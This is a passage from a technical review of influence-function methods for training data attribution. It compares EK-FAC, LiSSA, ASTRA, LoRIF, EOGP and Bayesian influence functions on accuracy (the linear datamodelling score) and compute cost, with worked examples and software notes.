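Luo and colleagues used Kronfluence, a PyTorch package that computes influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC. According to its description, *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, the package supports linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers and has no stable release yet. It can still be used on networks with other kinds of layers, but it leaves those layers out of the score.

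Bergson is a newer library for language models from EleutherAI, a research group (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). Version 2.4.0, released in October 2026, supports EK-FAC and ASTRA and can run on several machines for models with more than 70 billion parameters. The Bergson paper puts Kronfluence's range at models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also discusses dattri, which has benchmarks for models of up to 124 million parameters. Dattri offers both LiSSA and EK-FAC, so it is convenient for comparing the two methods on a small model.

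In Bergson, the command `bergson ekfac` runs the whole procedure. The command `bergson hessian <run_path> --method kfac --ev_correction`, given in Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, fits only the curvature. Omitting `--ev_correction` produces plain K-FAC.

Two of Bergson's defaults matter to users who assemble the steps separately. Bergson leaves out the layers' bias parameters unless the user includes them. When it builds an index of stored gradients, it also uses random projection to compress each layer's gradient to a 16-by-16 matrix. The compressed gradients don't fit EK-FAC's full-size eigenvectors, so the user has to turn projection off by setting its dimension to 0. Alternatively, the user can keep the products for a few queries in memory and compute the training gradients one batch at a time, without storing them.

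Bergson also works with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices beside each layer. The gradients then have far fewer entries, but the memory needed for the curvature shrinks much less. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and LoRA matrices of width 32, the number of trained weights falls from 16.8 million to 262,000. Each LoRA matrix still has one side of length 4,096, so EK-FAC needs a 4,096-by-4,096 eigenvector matrix for each. In total, EK-FAC stores 33.8 million numbers for the layer, down from 50.3 million without LoRA.

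Users still have to choose the damping λ, even with the measured eigenvalues and the software. EleutherAI warns that influence estimates for very small models are sensitive to the damping and that an untuned value can lower the LDS. The best λ for a small model may therefore not suit a larger one, though a small model is still convenient for testing the code.

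## How accurate each method is, and what combining them gains

An influence estimate can be accurate in two senses. The computed product can be close to the exact (G + λI)⁻¹v, and the scores can agree with the results of retraining the model on different data. One does not guarantee the other, because even an exact product gives only a damped, first-order estimate of the effect of retraining. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues compared the two solvers by how well they matched this damped estimate. Most later comparisons use the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which measures agreement with retraining.

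### The linear datamodelling score

Removing one example usually changes a network less than a new random seed does. The LDS gets a clearer signal by removing half of the training set at a time. Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and the usual procedure is:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training examples.
2. Train the model on each subset several times with different random seeds, and average the measured output f over the seeds.
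3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it leaves out. This sum predicts how far f will rise.
4. Rank the subsets by their average output and again by their predicted rise, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

With sᵢ for the influence score of example i, and f̄(Sⱼ) for the average output after training on subset Sⱼ, the score for one query is

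$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{\bar f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{100},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\notin S_j}s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{100}\Big)$$

where ρ is the rank correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Papers often sum the scores of the examples that stay in the subset instead. That reverses the predicted ranking, so anyone whose scores are positive when removal raises f must flip their sign first, or a good method will get a negative LDS.

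A small example shows what the LDS ignores. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ for every example, with squared loss, and the training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training gives θ = 3. If the measured output is θ itself, the influence scores are 2, 1, 0 and −3. There are six ways to keep half of the labels:

| Labels kept | Labels left out | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
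| 1 and 2 | 3 and 6 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 6 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 6 | 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The rankings agree, so the LDS is 1, but every predicted change is half the size of the actual one. This is because leaving out half of the labels removes half of the curvature, which the influence estimate doesn't account for. The LDS therefore doesn't measure whether a method predicts the size of a change.

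If the outputs and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a method with an LDS of 0.25 puts two random subsets in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An LDS of 0.5 corresponds to 67%, and 0.6 to 71%. Even perfect predictions would score below 1, because the measured outputs are averaged over a limited number of seeds and still contain noise.

Reducing that noise requires training many models. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used 100 seeds per subset for two small regression networks, 50 for their image classifiers and 10 for GPT-2. This meant training between 1,000 and 10,000 models per setting, which would be impractical for a large language model. For the image classifiers, they measured the log-odds of the correct class instead of the loss, because some outputs work better than others in practice.

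Random halves also differ from the changes a person makes when correcting labels. The person removes or relabels a small group of unusual examples, whereas each LDS prediction adds up the scores for half of the data. A single score that is far too large can spoil these sums even if the rest of the ranking is good. Conversely, a method with a decent LDS may rank the few wrong labels badly.

### The 2023 comparison of EK-FAC and LiSSA

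Before using EK-FAC on language models, Grosse and colleagues tested its accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which they computed by direct optimisation. They ran the same test on LiSSA and on the plain dot product of the query and training gradients, which is equivalent to replacing the curvature matrix with the identity.

The test covered two regression data sets and three image data sets, using small fully connected networks and a ResNet-20. For each of ten test examples, it compared the estimated influence of 500 random training examples with the PBRF, using Pearson correlation. The test was then repeated on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries. For that model, the PBRF could only be approximated, with a large number of optimisation steps.

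EK-FAC and LiSSA both had higher correlations than the gradient product in every task, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. The comparison was fair to LiSSA, which ran for as many steps as there were data points, with the scaling tuned to prevent divergence.

Grosse and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with the gradient product on one language-model query, the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" completed with "the Consumer Price Index". They ranked 100,000 training sequences with each method and checked each top 50 for the words "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation". At least one of these appeared in 36 of EK-FAC's sequences and 10 of the gradient product's. Shared words are only weak evidence of influence, but the gradient product's top result, a passage about deployed airbags and salvage titles for cars, had no obvious connection to the query.

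EK-FAC's errors may have had little effect on the correlations because Pearson correlation gives the most weight to extreme values and influence is highly concentrated. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Two methods that agree on a few very influential examples can therefore have similar correlations while disagreeing about most of the others.

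Damping can also hide errors in the estimated curvature. For EK-FAC on their language models, Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a paper on attribution software for large language models, uses the same rule for every EK-FAC implementation it compares. A few large eigenvalues can dominate the mean. If one direction has curvature 100 and 99 others have curvature 0.01, λ is about 0.1, ten times the curvature of the flat directions. The inverse then divides the gradient by roughly 0.1 in all 99 flat directions, whether or not EK-FAC has measured their curvature correctly.

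### Whether EK-FAC's error is smaller for large models

Zhu and Cangelosi go further than Grosse and colleagues and conclude that EK-FAC's error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's for large models. They derive a bound on the error of each method. The LiSSA bound, given earlier, shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The EK-FAC bound is

$$\lVert v\rVert\,\max_i\left|\frac{1}{\sigma_i+\lambda}-\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_i+\lambda}\right|$$

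where σᵢ is the true curvature in direction i and σ̂ᵢ is EK-FAC's value for it. This bound stays the same however much computation one spends on the product. Neither formula contains the size of the model, and nothing in the derivation shows that EK-FAC measures curvature better in larger models.

Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is smaller because the method needs no iterative refinement. The lack of refinement explains why EK-FAC is fast, but a method that stops after one calculation can still be wrong. The bounds are also only upper limits on the error, so a smaller bound would not prove a smaller error.

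Which method is more accurate depends on how many steps the Neumann series runs, as the earlier example with one steep and one flat direction shows. The exact product in the flat direction was 500. Suppose EK-FAC has the right eigenvectors but estimates the flat direction's curvature as 0.002 instead of 0.001. With λ = 0.001, EK-FAC gives 333. The Neumann series gives 82 after 100 steps and 417 after 1,000, and it becomes more accurate than EK-FAC after about 610 steps.

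The EK-FAC bound also assumes exact eigenvectors, which the two-weight example doesn't have. After five steps in that example, a Neumann series with the full curvature matrix and a step size of 0.04 has a slightly smaller worst-case error than EK-FAC. After 50 steps, its worst-case error is about 0.03 times the length of the query gradient, compared with 0.48 for EK-FAC.

A weaker claim is easier to defend, that EK-FAC may well be more accurate than LiSSA for a larger model when the number of steps is fixed. The largest eigenvalue tends to be higher in larger models, which forces LiSSA to take smaller steps. The step size Klochkov and Liu calculated for Mistral was a fifteenth of the one for ResNet-18, so each step makes about a fifteenth as much progress in a direction with the same low curvature. Any resulting advantage for EK-FAC would reflect the limited computing budget rather than the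 accuracy LiSSA can eventually reach.

Zhu and Cangelosi don't show which solver is more accurate either. They report LDS values from 0.43 to 0.50 on four image data sets but don't say which solver produced them, and they never compare the two.

### Which approximation costs the most accuracy

EK-FAC combines several approximations, and Hong and colleagues measured the effect of each one separately. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks were small enough for the researchers to compute and invert the Hessian directly. For each setting, they calculated the LDS from about 5,000 trained models (100 subsets with 50 seeds each).

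One study simplified the true Hessian in four steps. It replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, removed the links between layers to leave a block-diagonal matrix, approximated each layer's block with EK-FAC, and replaced EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues with K-FAC's products. Accuracy generally fell with these simplifications. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix had the highest LDS and scored about the same in most settings, followed by the block-diagonal matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

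Hong and colleagues also measured the error of each approximate inverse without retraining. They multiplied a training gradient v by the approximate inverse, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and compared it with v:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

An exact inverse would return v, so its error would be zero. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total increase in this error and the total fall in LDS. The network had eight layers of 16 units. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

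| Simplification | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 3% | under 1% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Removing links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Exact blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

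The abstract's claim that most of the error comes from K-FAC's eigenvalues is true at 10 and 100 epochs, but at 1,000 epochs the largest share comes from replacing the exact blocks with EK-FAC. Better eigenvalues cannot remove this share because it comes from EK-FAC's eigenvectors.

The simplifications that add the most error are often not the ones that lower the LDS most. At 1,000 epochs, removing the links between layers caused 8% of the error but 47% of the drop in LDS, while replacing the blocks with EK-FAC caused 51% of the error but 9% of the drop. At 10 epochs, replacing the blocks with EK-FAC raised the LDS slightly.

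One reason may be that the error formula measures relative errors, while influence scores depend on absolute ones. For example, if two directions have equal gradients but true curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and an approximation gets both curvatures wrong by the same factor, the formula counts the two errors equally. But the error in the flatter direction changes the influence score 1,000 times as much.

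The percentages are all shares of the gap between the methods, which had shrunk by 1,000 epochs, so a large percentage could be a small loss in absolute terms. The gap was larger in deeper networks, where interactions between layers accounted for more of the curvature and K-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less closely. Widening the layers affected the gap less than adding depth did.

These results support using better curvature approximations, but the test conditions differed from those in most applications. Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse without damping, so errors in flat directions may have mattered more than usual. The study also included no transformers, and it tested no iterative solver, so it does not show how LiSSA would have ranked.

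EK-FAC's advantage over K-FAC may not hold in every setting. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on language-model pretraining data with compressed gradients and found no clear benefit from correcting the eigenvalues.

### How ASTRA combines the two methods

EK-FAC gives a quick but biased answer, and the Neumann series removes bias slowly. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined them in ASTRA, short for "EKFAC-Accelerated Neumann Series Iterations for Training Data Attribution". It repeats the update

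$$r_{k+1}=r_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,r_k-v\big]$$

where r_k is the current estimate of the product, P is EK-FAC's approximation of G, and G̃_k is the curvature matrix of a random batch. The preconditioner has its own damping, λ̃, which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues set equal to λ.

The expression in square brackets measures how far the current estimate is from solving the equation. To compute it, ASTRA multiplies r_k by the batch's curvature matrix without forming the matrix, as LiSSA does. ASTRA then applies EK-FAC's inverse to the expression, which makes the steps larger in flat directions and smaller in steep ones, whereas LiSSA uses the same step size in every direction.

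If the iteration starts from zero, the expression in brackets is −v. With α = 1 and λ̃ = λ, the first step gives

$$r_1=(P+\lambda I)^{-1}v$$

which is exactly EK-FAC's answer. In practice, ASTRA starts from this answer and uses the remaining steps to correct it.

The correction stops when (G + λI)r = v, and P does not appear in that equation. Errors in EK-FAC therefore affect the speed of ASTRA but not the answer it approaches. Since G̃_k covers all layers together, the iteration also restores the links between layers that EK-FAC leaves out.

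In the two-weight example, EK-FAC's undamped answer for the query gradient (2, −1) was five times too small. The table shows the error that remains, as a share of the exact product, when every step uses the full curvature matrix. ASTRA starts from zero with a step size of 1, and the plain Neumann series uses a step size of 0.04.

| Steps | ASTRA | Plain Neumann series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
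| 5 | 33% | 73% |
| 10 | 11% | 53% |
| 20 | 1% | 28% |

ASTRA gains much more when curvature varies widely and EK-FAC gets it roughly right. In the example with one steep and one flat direction, EK-FAC's estimate of 333 is a third below the exact value of 500. The next two ASTRA steps raise it to 444 and 481, while the plain series needs about 1,800 steps to reach 481.

Preconditioning helps least where EK-FAC is badly wrong. In the two-parameter network with one parameter per layer, EK-FAC multiplied the gradient in the flat direction by 3.85 instead of the correct 100. With a step size of 1, ASTRA would need 100 steps to bring that multiplier to 98. Large networks may contain many such directions, in which changes to different layers cancel out.

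A step size of 1 is also risky when batches are small, because the preconditioner amplifies the batch noise in flat directions. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared step sizes, LiSSA's best value varied between data sets, while ASTRA's was 0.01 on all four, which saves a lot of tuning.

Judging by its training curves, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps in these tests, but some directions may not have converged by then. With a step size of 0.01, the flat direction in the two-parameter network would move only from 3.85 to about 11 in 200 steps, which is so slow that the curves would look almost level.

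### How much the LDS improves

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on regression data, digits, clothing images, colour photographs and text. In one setting, 30% of the clothing images had random labels and training stopped after three epochs. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings. In many of them, the LDS was about 0.5 with a single trained model, and averaging the influence scores from several models often raised it to 0.6.

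The largest gain was on a ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on 3,072 colour photographs. ASTRA's averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. By the earlier calculation, ASTRA orders about 71% of pairs of subsets correctly and EK-FAC about 58%. ASTRA can correct the errors that EK-FAC makes in convolutional layers because it multiplies by the actual curvature matrix.

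Averaging helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. The averaged models come from different random seeds, so averaging cancels some of the variation due to training, but it can't cancel an error that EK-FAC makes in the same way for every model. On the clothing images, most of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after averaging. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that random variation between training runs mainly limited accuracy there, so that improving the product for one model made little difference.

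Both methods used the same layers and damping, so differences in the inverse-Hessian-vector product probably explain most of the improvement. But the damping λ came from a formula and was not tuned for EK-FAC, so a different value might have improved EK-FAC's results and narrowed the gap. The text experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,656 sequences and measured influence only through the MLP layers, so it is unclear how much ASTRA would improve the LDS for a language model with billions of parameters.

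ASTRA can also improve SOURCE, the method that approximates the whole training run. SOURCE divides training into segments, three in these experiments, and part of the calculation for each segment is close to an inverse-Hessian-vector product. Using ASTRA instead of EK-FAC for that part raised the LDS in most settings. SOURCE does not assume that training has converged, so this combination may suit models whose training was stopped early.

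### What happens without the flat directions

ASTRA's advantage over LiSSA is greatest in flat directions. These directions matter, since the LDS fell substantially when Wang, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the steep ones. They ran this test on the networks trained on digits and clothing images, and used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to separate the directions by curvature because they could not compute the true eigenvectors for networks of this size.

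They defined five sets of directions, each with curvature above a different threshold, from 0.1 for the smallest set to 0.00001 for the largest. They projected each intermediate product from LiSSA and ASTRA onto each set and calculated the LDS from that projection alone.

With LiSSA, the product converged quickly in the steep directions but slowly in the flatter ones, and the LDS for the larger sets kept rising as the flatter directions converged. ASTRA showed the same pattern with much less delay.

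Removing the flat directions lowered the LDS, which is also evidence against methods that compress gradients by keeping only the directions with the most curvature. However, the experiment used a small damping of 0.0001 to make the effect of flat directions visible. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that heavier damping would shrink this effect and reduce ASTRA's advantage over LiSSA.

### Why LiSSA often scores worse than EK-FAC

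LiSSA makes no assumptions about how layers or activations are related. With enough steps and large enough batches, it should compute the damped product more accurately than EK-FAC. But Wang, Nguyen and colleagues point out that it has done poorly in several published comparisons, sometimes worse than the plain gradient product. They also note that many researchers have chosen EK-FAC instead.

Stopping too early is one likely cause. An implementation that starts from the query gradient initially ranks examples in the same order as the gradient product, and its estimate improves last in the flat directions, which the LDS depends on. *HyperINF* (2024) notes that people often assume LiSSA has converged after a reasonable number of steps, although earlier work had questioned this.

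Stopping LiSSA early would usually leave its result between the gradient product and the correct answer, so when it scores below the gradient product, the run was more likely unstable. *HyperINF* writes the iteration without a step size, which works only if no eigenvalue of the curvature matrix exceeds 1. Klochkov and Liu measured a largest eigenvalue of 270 for an ordinary image classifier, so that version would diverge almost immediately unless one first rescaled the loss.

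Batches that are too small can also make LiSSA diverge, even with a suitable step size. Klochkov and Liu found no earlier work on this problem, so comparisons from before 2024 may have used batches that were too small.

Some comparisons also use different damping for each method. A researcher might run LiSSA with its default of 0.001 and EK-FAC with a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. The two methods would then estimate different quantities, and the LDS would partly measure which damping suited the model better.

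Running LiSSA for longer won't always raise its LDS, because stopping early adds damping, which can improve the score when λ is too small. To compare the solvers fairly, one has to give them the same λ, check that LiSSA has converged, and repeat the test at several values of λ.

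## What each method costs, and when to choose it

An influence calculation has three steps that require compute. Fitting the curvature happens once per model. Solving computes an inverse-Hessian-vector product and happens once per vector. Scoring computes the gradients of the training examples and takes their dot products with the solved vector.

The Neumann series needs no fitting, but each solve can take thousands of steps. Fitting EK-FAC takes two passes over the data, but each solve then needs only a few matrix multiplications per layer. Scoring takes the same amount of compute with either method, because the training gradients do not depend on the solver. The choice therefore depends mainly on how many vectors need a solve.

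### How many solves each job takes

Ranking every training example by its effect on one query takes one solve. To explain 300 blocked emails separately, the owner of the spam filter needs 300 solves. Ranking the examples by their effect on the average loss over all 300 emails takes only one, because the average of the emails' gradients is a single vector. *Concept Influence* (2026), a paper that traces traits such as "evil" in fine-tuned language models to their training data, averages the gradients of several responses in this way.

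The curvature matrix is symmetric, so one can solve for the training examples instead of the queries. Wang and colleagues solve for the queries because there are usually far fewer queries than training examples. With five suspect labels and 300 blocked emails, solving for the five training gradients would take less work.

Self-influence, which people use to look for wrong labels, needs the most solves. Each example is its own query, so n examples take n solves. With the Neumann series, this means n separate runs. With EK-FAC, one rotates each example's gradient D into the eigenvector basis and computes

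$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\big(Q_S^{\top} D\,Q_A\big)_{ij}^{2}}{\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda}$$

for each layer, then adds up the layers. This takes little more work than computing the gradient.

Computing the weight update for a batch of label corrections takes one solve, however large the batch is. Multiplying by H⁻¹ is linear, so H⁻¹g₁ + H⁻¹g₂ equals H⁻¹(g₁ + g₂), and we can add the gradients before solving. One solve gives the complete update for the 415 flipped emails in Koh and Liang's spam filter.

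### A budget for one million examples

Suppose there are one million training examples, each Neumann solve takes 2,000 steps with 32 examples per step, and EK-FAC makes its two passes over a sample of 100,000 examples. The table lists the work in single-example gradients, with a curvature product for one example counted as one gradient. It omits EK-FAC's solves, which are comparatively small.

| Job | Neumann solves | EK-FAC fit | Training gradients, either method | Neumann total | EK-FAC total |
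|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all examples for 1 query | 64,000 | 200,000 | 1 million | 1.06 million | 1.2 million |
| Rank all examples for 1,000 queries | 64 million | 200,000 | 1 million | 65 million | 1.2 million |
| Self-influence of every example | 64 billion | 200,000 | 1 million | 64 billion | 1.2 million |
| One weight update for 10,000 corrected labels | 64,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 84,000 | 220,000 |

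For a single query, the choice of solver hardly changes the total computation, because most of it goes to scoring. With four or more queries, EK-FAC needs less computation than the Neumann series, and with 1,000 it needs about a fiftieth as much. At 1,000 gradients a second, EK-FAC would compute every self-influence score in 20 minutes, while the Neumann series would take two years.

Both methods take somewhat longer than these counts imply. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so a curvature product with three forward passes and one backward pass takes about as long as 1.7 gradient computations. EK-FAC's extra matrix multiplications add roughly half the time of a gradient computation per example in a square layer. The two corrections are similar in size, so they barely change the comparison.

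The settings matter more. If the flat directions need 20,000 steps instead of 2,000, one Neumann solve takes 640,000 gradients, more than three times as many as the whole EK-FAC fit. *Concept Influence* fits EK-FAC on only 5,000 examples by default, includes only some of the layers, and saves the result to disk for later runs. Two passes over 5,000 examples take 10,000 gradients, fewer than a single Neumann solve in the table. Each eigenvalue is then an average of 5,000 squared numbers, with a sampling error of about 2% if the gradients are normally distributed and more if a few examples have extreme gradients.

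In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed the methods on a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. They used ten queries, each with 500 candidate training examples. LiSSA took 1.25 hours per query. EK-FAC took 1.17 hours to fit and then 3.6 seconds per query, so it was faster even for a single query. For all ten queries, LiSSA took about 12.5 hours and EK-FAC about 1.2 hours.

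Conjugate gradients took 15 minutes per query in the same test, so they are faster than EK-FAC for up to four queries on a model and data set this small. Bao and colleagues also used the conjugate-gradient scores as the reference for accuracy. LiSSA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the reference, and EK-FAC's had 0.61. Two iterative solvers should agree almost perfectly if both have converged when solving with the same matrix, so LiSSA probably needed more than 1.25 hours or better settings.

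### Filtering the candidates

For a language model, even one pass over the training data can be impractical, because computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did.

Filtering reduces the number of training texts that need gradients. A common filter, TF-IDF, ranks the texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Only the top-ranked texts are kept, perhaps 10,000 of them. Bao and colleagues instead turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning and keep the texts whose vectors are closest to the query's.

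Filtering the candidates changes which solver needs less computation. With 10,000 candidates instead of a million, one query in the budget above takes 74,000 gradients with the Neumann series and 210,000 with EK-FAC.

However, a filter removes influential examples that don't resemble the query. In a spam classifier with a constant term, for example, wrong labels on unrelated emails can raise the spam probability of every email. A search restricted to emails similar to the blocked one would miss those mislabeled emails. Filtering also makes queries harder to compare, because a difference between their lists of influential examples may come from the filter.

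### Sharing one pass between queries

The compute estimate for 1,000 queries assumes that all of them share one pass over the training data. If each query had its own pass, scoring would take a billion gradients with either method. The Neumann solves would add only 6% to that, so EK-FAC would have almost no advantage.

For several queries to share one pass over the training data, one first solves for all of them and keeps the resulting vectors in memory. One then computes each training gradient, takes its dot product with every stored vector, and discards the gradient. Memory limits the number of queries because each stored vector has one entry for every parameter under study.

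Low-rank approximation lets more queries fit in memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a solved vector contains 16.8 million numbers. Storing it as a product of two matrices of width 32 takes 262,000 numbers, a 64th of the space. On a language model with 52 billion parameters, this compression hardly changed the influence scores and allowed hundreds of queries to be processed in one pass.

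Batching works only if the queries are known in advance. Someone who finds a new blocked email next week needs another pass, unless the training gradients are still available.

### Storing compressed gradients

Full gradients are too large to store. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 GB. A million of them would take 16 petabytes, and reading them from disk would take longer than recomputing them.

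LoRIF compresses each gradient in two steps. It first shrinks both dimensions of a layer's gradient matrix by multiplying it by a random matrix on each side, then approximates the result as a product of two thin matrices. For a layer of GPT2-small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, shrinking each side by a factor of 4 leaves a 192 × 768 matrix, which has 147,456 numbers. A rank-1 approximation of that matrix stores 192 + 768 = 960 numbers, about 150 times fewer.

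The curvature matrix for the shrunken gradients would still take 87 GB for this one layer. LoRIF keeps only the directions with the highest curvature, for example 4,096 of them, and treats the curvature in the remaining directions as zero. The inverse then divides by λ in those remaining directions.

*LoRIF* compares the method with EK-FAC and with LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the shrunken gradients without the low-rank step. The test used GPT2-small, 232,585 training sequences and a batch of 487 queries.

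| Method | Preparation | Storage | Time per query batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, large | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, medium | 48 minutes | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, small | 18 minutes | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |

EK-FAC was the most accurate method, but it recomputed the training gradients for every batch of queries. Ten batches would take 207 hours with EK-FAC and about 7 hours with the large version of LoRIF. Some of this gap probably comes from the software. LoGRA's pass over the same sequences took as little as 15 minutes, so EK-FAC must have spent most of its 20 hours per batch handling full-size gradients, which a better implementation might speed up.

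The smaller versions of LoRIF lose a lot of accuracy. An LDS of 0.14 may be enough to find a few relevant texts for a person to read, but it is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a correction. In the leave-one-out test on 1,024 sequences, which is closer to correcting individual labels, LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA.

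On larger models, computing the gradients once takes nearly all the preparation time. For OLMo-3-7B and 2.2 million training examples, the most accurate version of LoRIF took 72 hours to prepare on one H200 processor, then under 8 minutes per batch of 1,000 queries. For Apertus-70B and 3.8 million examples, it took 200 hours on two processors, then 14 minutes per batch.

Retraining these models for the LDS would have taken too much compute, so *LoRIF* took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the query's probability rose. On OLMo-3-7B, it rose by 0.99% with LoRIF's examples and 0.55% with LoGRA's. This measure agreed closely with the LDS for gradient-based methods on GPT2-small, but a single step changes a model much less than retraining on corrected data does.

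LoRIF has a disadvantage for finding wrong labels because it computes the curvature from the stored training gradients. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which understates the influence of wrong labels.

EOGP, a newer method from Heo and colleagues, estimates the curvature with EK-FAC, using labels drawn from the model. It projects each gradient onto the steepest EK-FAC directions and divides each coordinate by the square root of its damped curvature. It then reduces the number of coordinates further with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the gradients vary most. Finally, it stores only the sign of each coordinate and one average absolute value per layer, so 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 in the same layer become 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3.

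On GPT-2, EOGP predicted the results of retraining better than LoRIF and the other compression methods, with a sixteenth of their storage per example. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage. It needed less than 16 KB per example, so a million examples would fit in 16 GB. However, the test on these larger models measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, so EOGP could do well while reproducing EK-FAC's errors. EOGP also discards the flattest directions, which mattered for accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

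*Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to imitate a larger model's influence rankings, which avoids computing a gradient for every example. The encoder processes examples 18 times faster than the quickest comparable substitute. It is useful for screening a very large pool, but it adds its own errors to those in the rankings it learned from.

### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also estimates influence, but without a curvature matrix. The method adds random noise to gradient descent so that the parameters vary around their trained values, with a penalty that keeps them close. At each step, it records the loss on every training example and every query. The covariance between a training example's loss and a query's loss over these steps estimates the example's influence on the query.

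This works because the parameters wander furthest in flat directions. If the summed loss is quadratic with Hessian H, their covariance matrix is (H + γI)⁻¹, where γ is the strength of the penalty. To first order, the covariance between two losses is therefore

$$\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

which is the damped influence estimate. Kreer and colleagues define the influence as the negative of this covariance because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight.

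In the five-label example, the summed loss has curvature 5, so without a penalty θ varies around 2 with variance 1/5. The gradient is 1 for the query loss and −4 for the loss on the wrong label, so the first-order covariance of the two losses is −0.8, which is the estimated change in the query loss from removing that label. The exact covariance is −0.78 because it also includes the curvature of the two losses.

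The method works on any differentiable model and needs no fitting, but each sample of the parameters requires a forward pass over all the candidates and queries. With 2,000 samples and the million examples in the budget, that is two billion forward passes, which take as much compute as about 670 million gradients, compared with 1.2 million for EK-FAC.

The comparison looks different with few candidates. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 sequences on 18 queries in Pythia language models of different sizes. On the largest models, their Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. But they fitted EK-FAC in two passes over a million sequences, which took two million gradients, while their method needed the equivalent of about 340,000. Fitting EK-FAC on 5,000 sequences would take only 10,000 gradients and might reverse the result. EK-FAC's fitted matrices also took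 up 41 GiB on disk for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, whereas the Bayesian method stores little besides the recorded losses.

On a ResNet-9 trained on colour photographs, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, and EK-FAC was about five times faster. Matching EK-FAC's accuracy is a modest standard here, since EK-FAC tends to do poorly on convolutional networks. On a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method reached an LDS of only 0.11 after a wide search over settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for the plain gradient product. The Bayesian method is therefore least convincing on language models, where it could save the most time. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to sampling difficulty and expect better samplers to raise it.

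It is most clearly useful for measuring influence between individual tokens. The recorded losses contain one value per token, so a single run gives the influence of every training token on every query token. EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each query token.

### Which method suits which job

| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model with up to a few thousand parameters | Direct inversion | The Hessian fits in memory, and inverting it takes less than a second. |
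| One query or one weight update, on a network with layers that EK-FAC doesn't support | Neumann series | It needs only curvature products and has no fitting cost. |
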